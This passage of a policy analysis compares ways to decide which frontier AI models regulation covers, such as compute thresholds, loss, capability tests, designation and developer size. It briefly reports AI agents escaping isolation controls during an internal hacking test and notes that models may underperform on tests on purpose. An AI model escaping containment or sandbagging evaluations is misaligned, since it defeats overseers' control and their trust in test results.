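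A fixed threshold also covers less as methods improve. Nesov guesses that techniques introduced in 2026 let developers get the same result with about a third of the compute. A developer could then match C, which took 3 × 10^26 operations, with 10^26, which is not above the threshold. A second improvement of the same size would reduce this to about 3.3 × 10^25, less than B took. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, commented on the draft of California's expert report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It favoured thresholds because they help to keep a law narrow and proportionate, but warned that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete.

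#### What the Hugging Face break-in adds

McCandlish also blames the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, but this claim is harder to establish. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The state may have meant the harm done rather than training compute, since the law requires reports only of certain serious incidents. McCandlish concedes that Anthropic does not know how other developers train their models, so he may not know how much compute OpenAI used to train its agents.

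The break-in is better evidence of a problem with when the duties begin. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models were running with reduced safeguards, for an internal test of their hacking skills, when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models involved in the summer's incidents were still unreleased. A duty that began only at release would have come too late, even with a perfect measure of danger. Outside evaluation under the EU code comes before release, but often after months of internal use and testing.

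OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Other triggers

Legislators could lower the compute threshold or replace it. Either option would change who decides which models the law covers, and a developer could try to get around either one.

| Trigger | Who decides | Effect on the three models | How a developer could game it |
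|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute limit (10^25) | Legislators set the limit and the developer does the counting | Treats B and C alike, leaves out A | Stop just below the limit, or train a small model on a large one's answers |
| Capability test | Whoever designs and runs the test | Singles out B if the test covers hacking | Train the model for the test, or make it underperform |
| Official designation | A regulator | Singles out B if officials know what it can do | Withhold bad results, or lobby officials |
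| Size of the developer | Legislators set the limits and company accounts settle the rest | Treats all three alike | Have an unaffiliated partner train the model, or move spending into another year |

#### A lower compute limit

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers' models. It has also drafted a federal bill with this threshold, which was circulating in Congress by October. Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He also argues that compliance costs would fall hardest on small developers and so help the richest laboratories.

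A rough calculation shows why start-ups might worry. Suppose a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second runs at 40% of that speed and costs $2 an hour to rent. The cost of a training run is then

operations ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) × $2.

A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million. By the same formula, A cost about $8 million, B $56 million and C $417 million. As chips become cheaper, more companies will be able to afford a run of 10^25 operations.

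Sacks has a good argument against using a threshold of 10^25 alone, but the argument is much weaker against a rule that also sets a high revenue threshold, as the California and Illinois laws do for their heavier duties. Under such a rule, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would not have to pay for an audit, while our developer would have to account for model B.

In the draft bill's second step, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the Commerce Department would make that decision. Officials would therefore choose which models to examine based on compute, and which to block based on expected harm.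 This is closer to a system of rules that tighten in steps as risk rises than any of the four texts in the first table.

Any compute limit gives developers a reason to build a large model and train a small one on its answers. This technique, called distillation, can give the small model much of the large model's skill for a fraction of the compute. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's smaller models learned partly from Mythos in this way. The state definitions count the compute used to train the small model and to modify an earlier model, but they do not expressly count the compute used for the large model. The EU's total includes compute used to generate artificial training data, which narrows this loophole.

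#### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Kaplan discusses a measure that is closer to capability than compute is. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text after its first stage of training. Researchers often convert it into perplexity:

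perplexity = e^loss,

where the loss is the average of −ln *p*, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Pachocki proposed using loss to slow development, but a legislature could also use it to decide which models need outside evaluation. Unlike compute, loss would immediately reflect a better algorithm. But Kaplan cautions that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. B learned much of its hacking in that stage, so its loss might look ordinary. Loss also depends on the text the model has to predict, so a regulator would have to choose a common sample and keep it secret.

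#### Capability tests

The US executive order of June 2026 already uses a capability test for hacking. A ballot measure proposed in California for 2026 would have used both a capability test and measures of company size. A new state commission would have set a capability threshold and regulated large enough companies that controlled AI systems above it, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature.

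The developer is usually the only one who can test a model early on. A developer that expects a bad result can ask easy questions, give the model poor tools, or stop after one attempt. A model may also underperform on purpose. A regulator could reduce these problems by supplying a short secret test, having outsiders run it, and repeating it on the released model.

For our developer, this could mean a day of testing for each model. A might pass every part and need nothing more, while C might need a modest evaluation. B's hacking score would lead to a longer evaluation, with access to the version without safeguards. The scarce experts would then spend most of their time on the most dangerous model. But nobody has shown that a one-day test can reliably find models like B.

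Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes that scrutiny increase in three stages. Companies would test their own models, qualified outsiders would assess them independently, and governments would test for the gravest risks. The government test would be mandatory before the release of "frontier-defining" models. Microsoft justifies this by saying that such models are novel and that only governments have certain expertise and sensitive data. Unlike the state laws, the proposal has a graduated structure, but its effect depends heavily on who decides which models are frontier-defining. Model B might not qualify if officials judged models by their general ability.

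#### Official designation

Designation lets an official correct the mistakes of any formula, such as a compute threshold that leaves out a small model specialized in viruses. But developers will find it hard to plan for a rule that officials apply case by case.

Designation depends on officials finding out what B can do, and the company has little reason to tell them. It also gives officials room for favouritism, as critics of the secret US scheme have argued. Published criteria, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal make abuse harder, but they slow the decision. If designating B took four months, the company could sell it to thousands of customers in that time.

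#### The size of the developer

Company accounts are easier to check than training compute, and a developer knows its revenue and spending in advance. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation. It covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. By the estimate above, even model A cost more than $5 million.

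The California ballot measure, published as the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, listed more signs of a company's size, including a market value above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, and more than 500 employees who work on AI. Because there were so many criteria, a company could not easily escape coverage by changing one of them.

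A developer's size cannot be used to rank its own models by risk, so size works best as a criterion when combined with a capability test. A law could require every large developer to let outsiders screen each new model, and reserve deep evaluation for models that do well on dangerous tasks. It could also allow a small company with an unusually dangerous model to be designated for coverage.

### Who can change the thresholds

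Of the texts in the first table, only the EU's lets a regulator change the threshold without new legislation, and the Commission has so far kept it at 10^25.

California considered giving its officials similar powers. SB 1047 would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set compute limits by regulation from 2027, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The original limit would have stayed in force until the agency acted. But the bill also required a training cost of more than $100 million, so it would not have covered B at any compute limit. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definitions. The amendments of September 2025 removed this power and left the Department of Technology to advise the legislature, according to California Assembly analysts.

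The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will apply to them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify who meets it. The first criterion weighs against a switch to capability tests, since nobody can know a model's score before training it. A compute threshold is simple and gives developers early notice, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as Anthropic's disclosure contradicted the public estimates.

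The California Department of Technology accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. That was before the summer's break-ins and six months before Anthropic disclosed its figures. But the department must also assess recent evidence, so it can still consider both.

Researchers disagree about how much legislators should settle in advance. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a transparency law also has to define who must disclose, and the current definition leaves out B.

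The federal FRONTIER Act would make correction harder, since officials could not lower its compute threshold to the 10^25 that Anthropic recommends.

A second group of California advisers has recommended much more than a new number. In November 2026, the state published a report by its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would cover B before its release. But unless the testing varied with danger, the same few evaluators would also have to test A and thousands of harmless models like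 it.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
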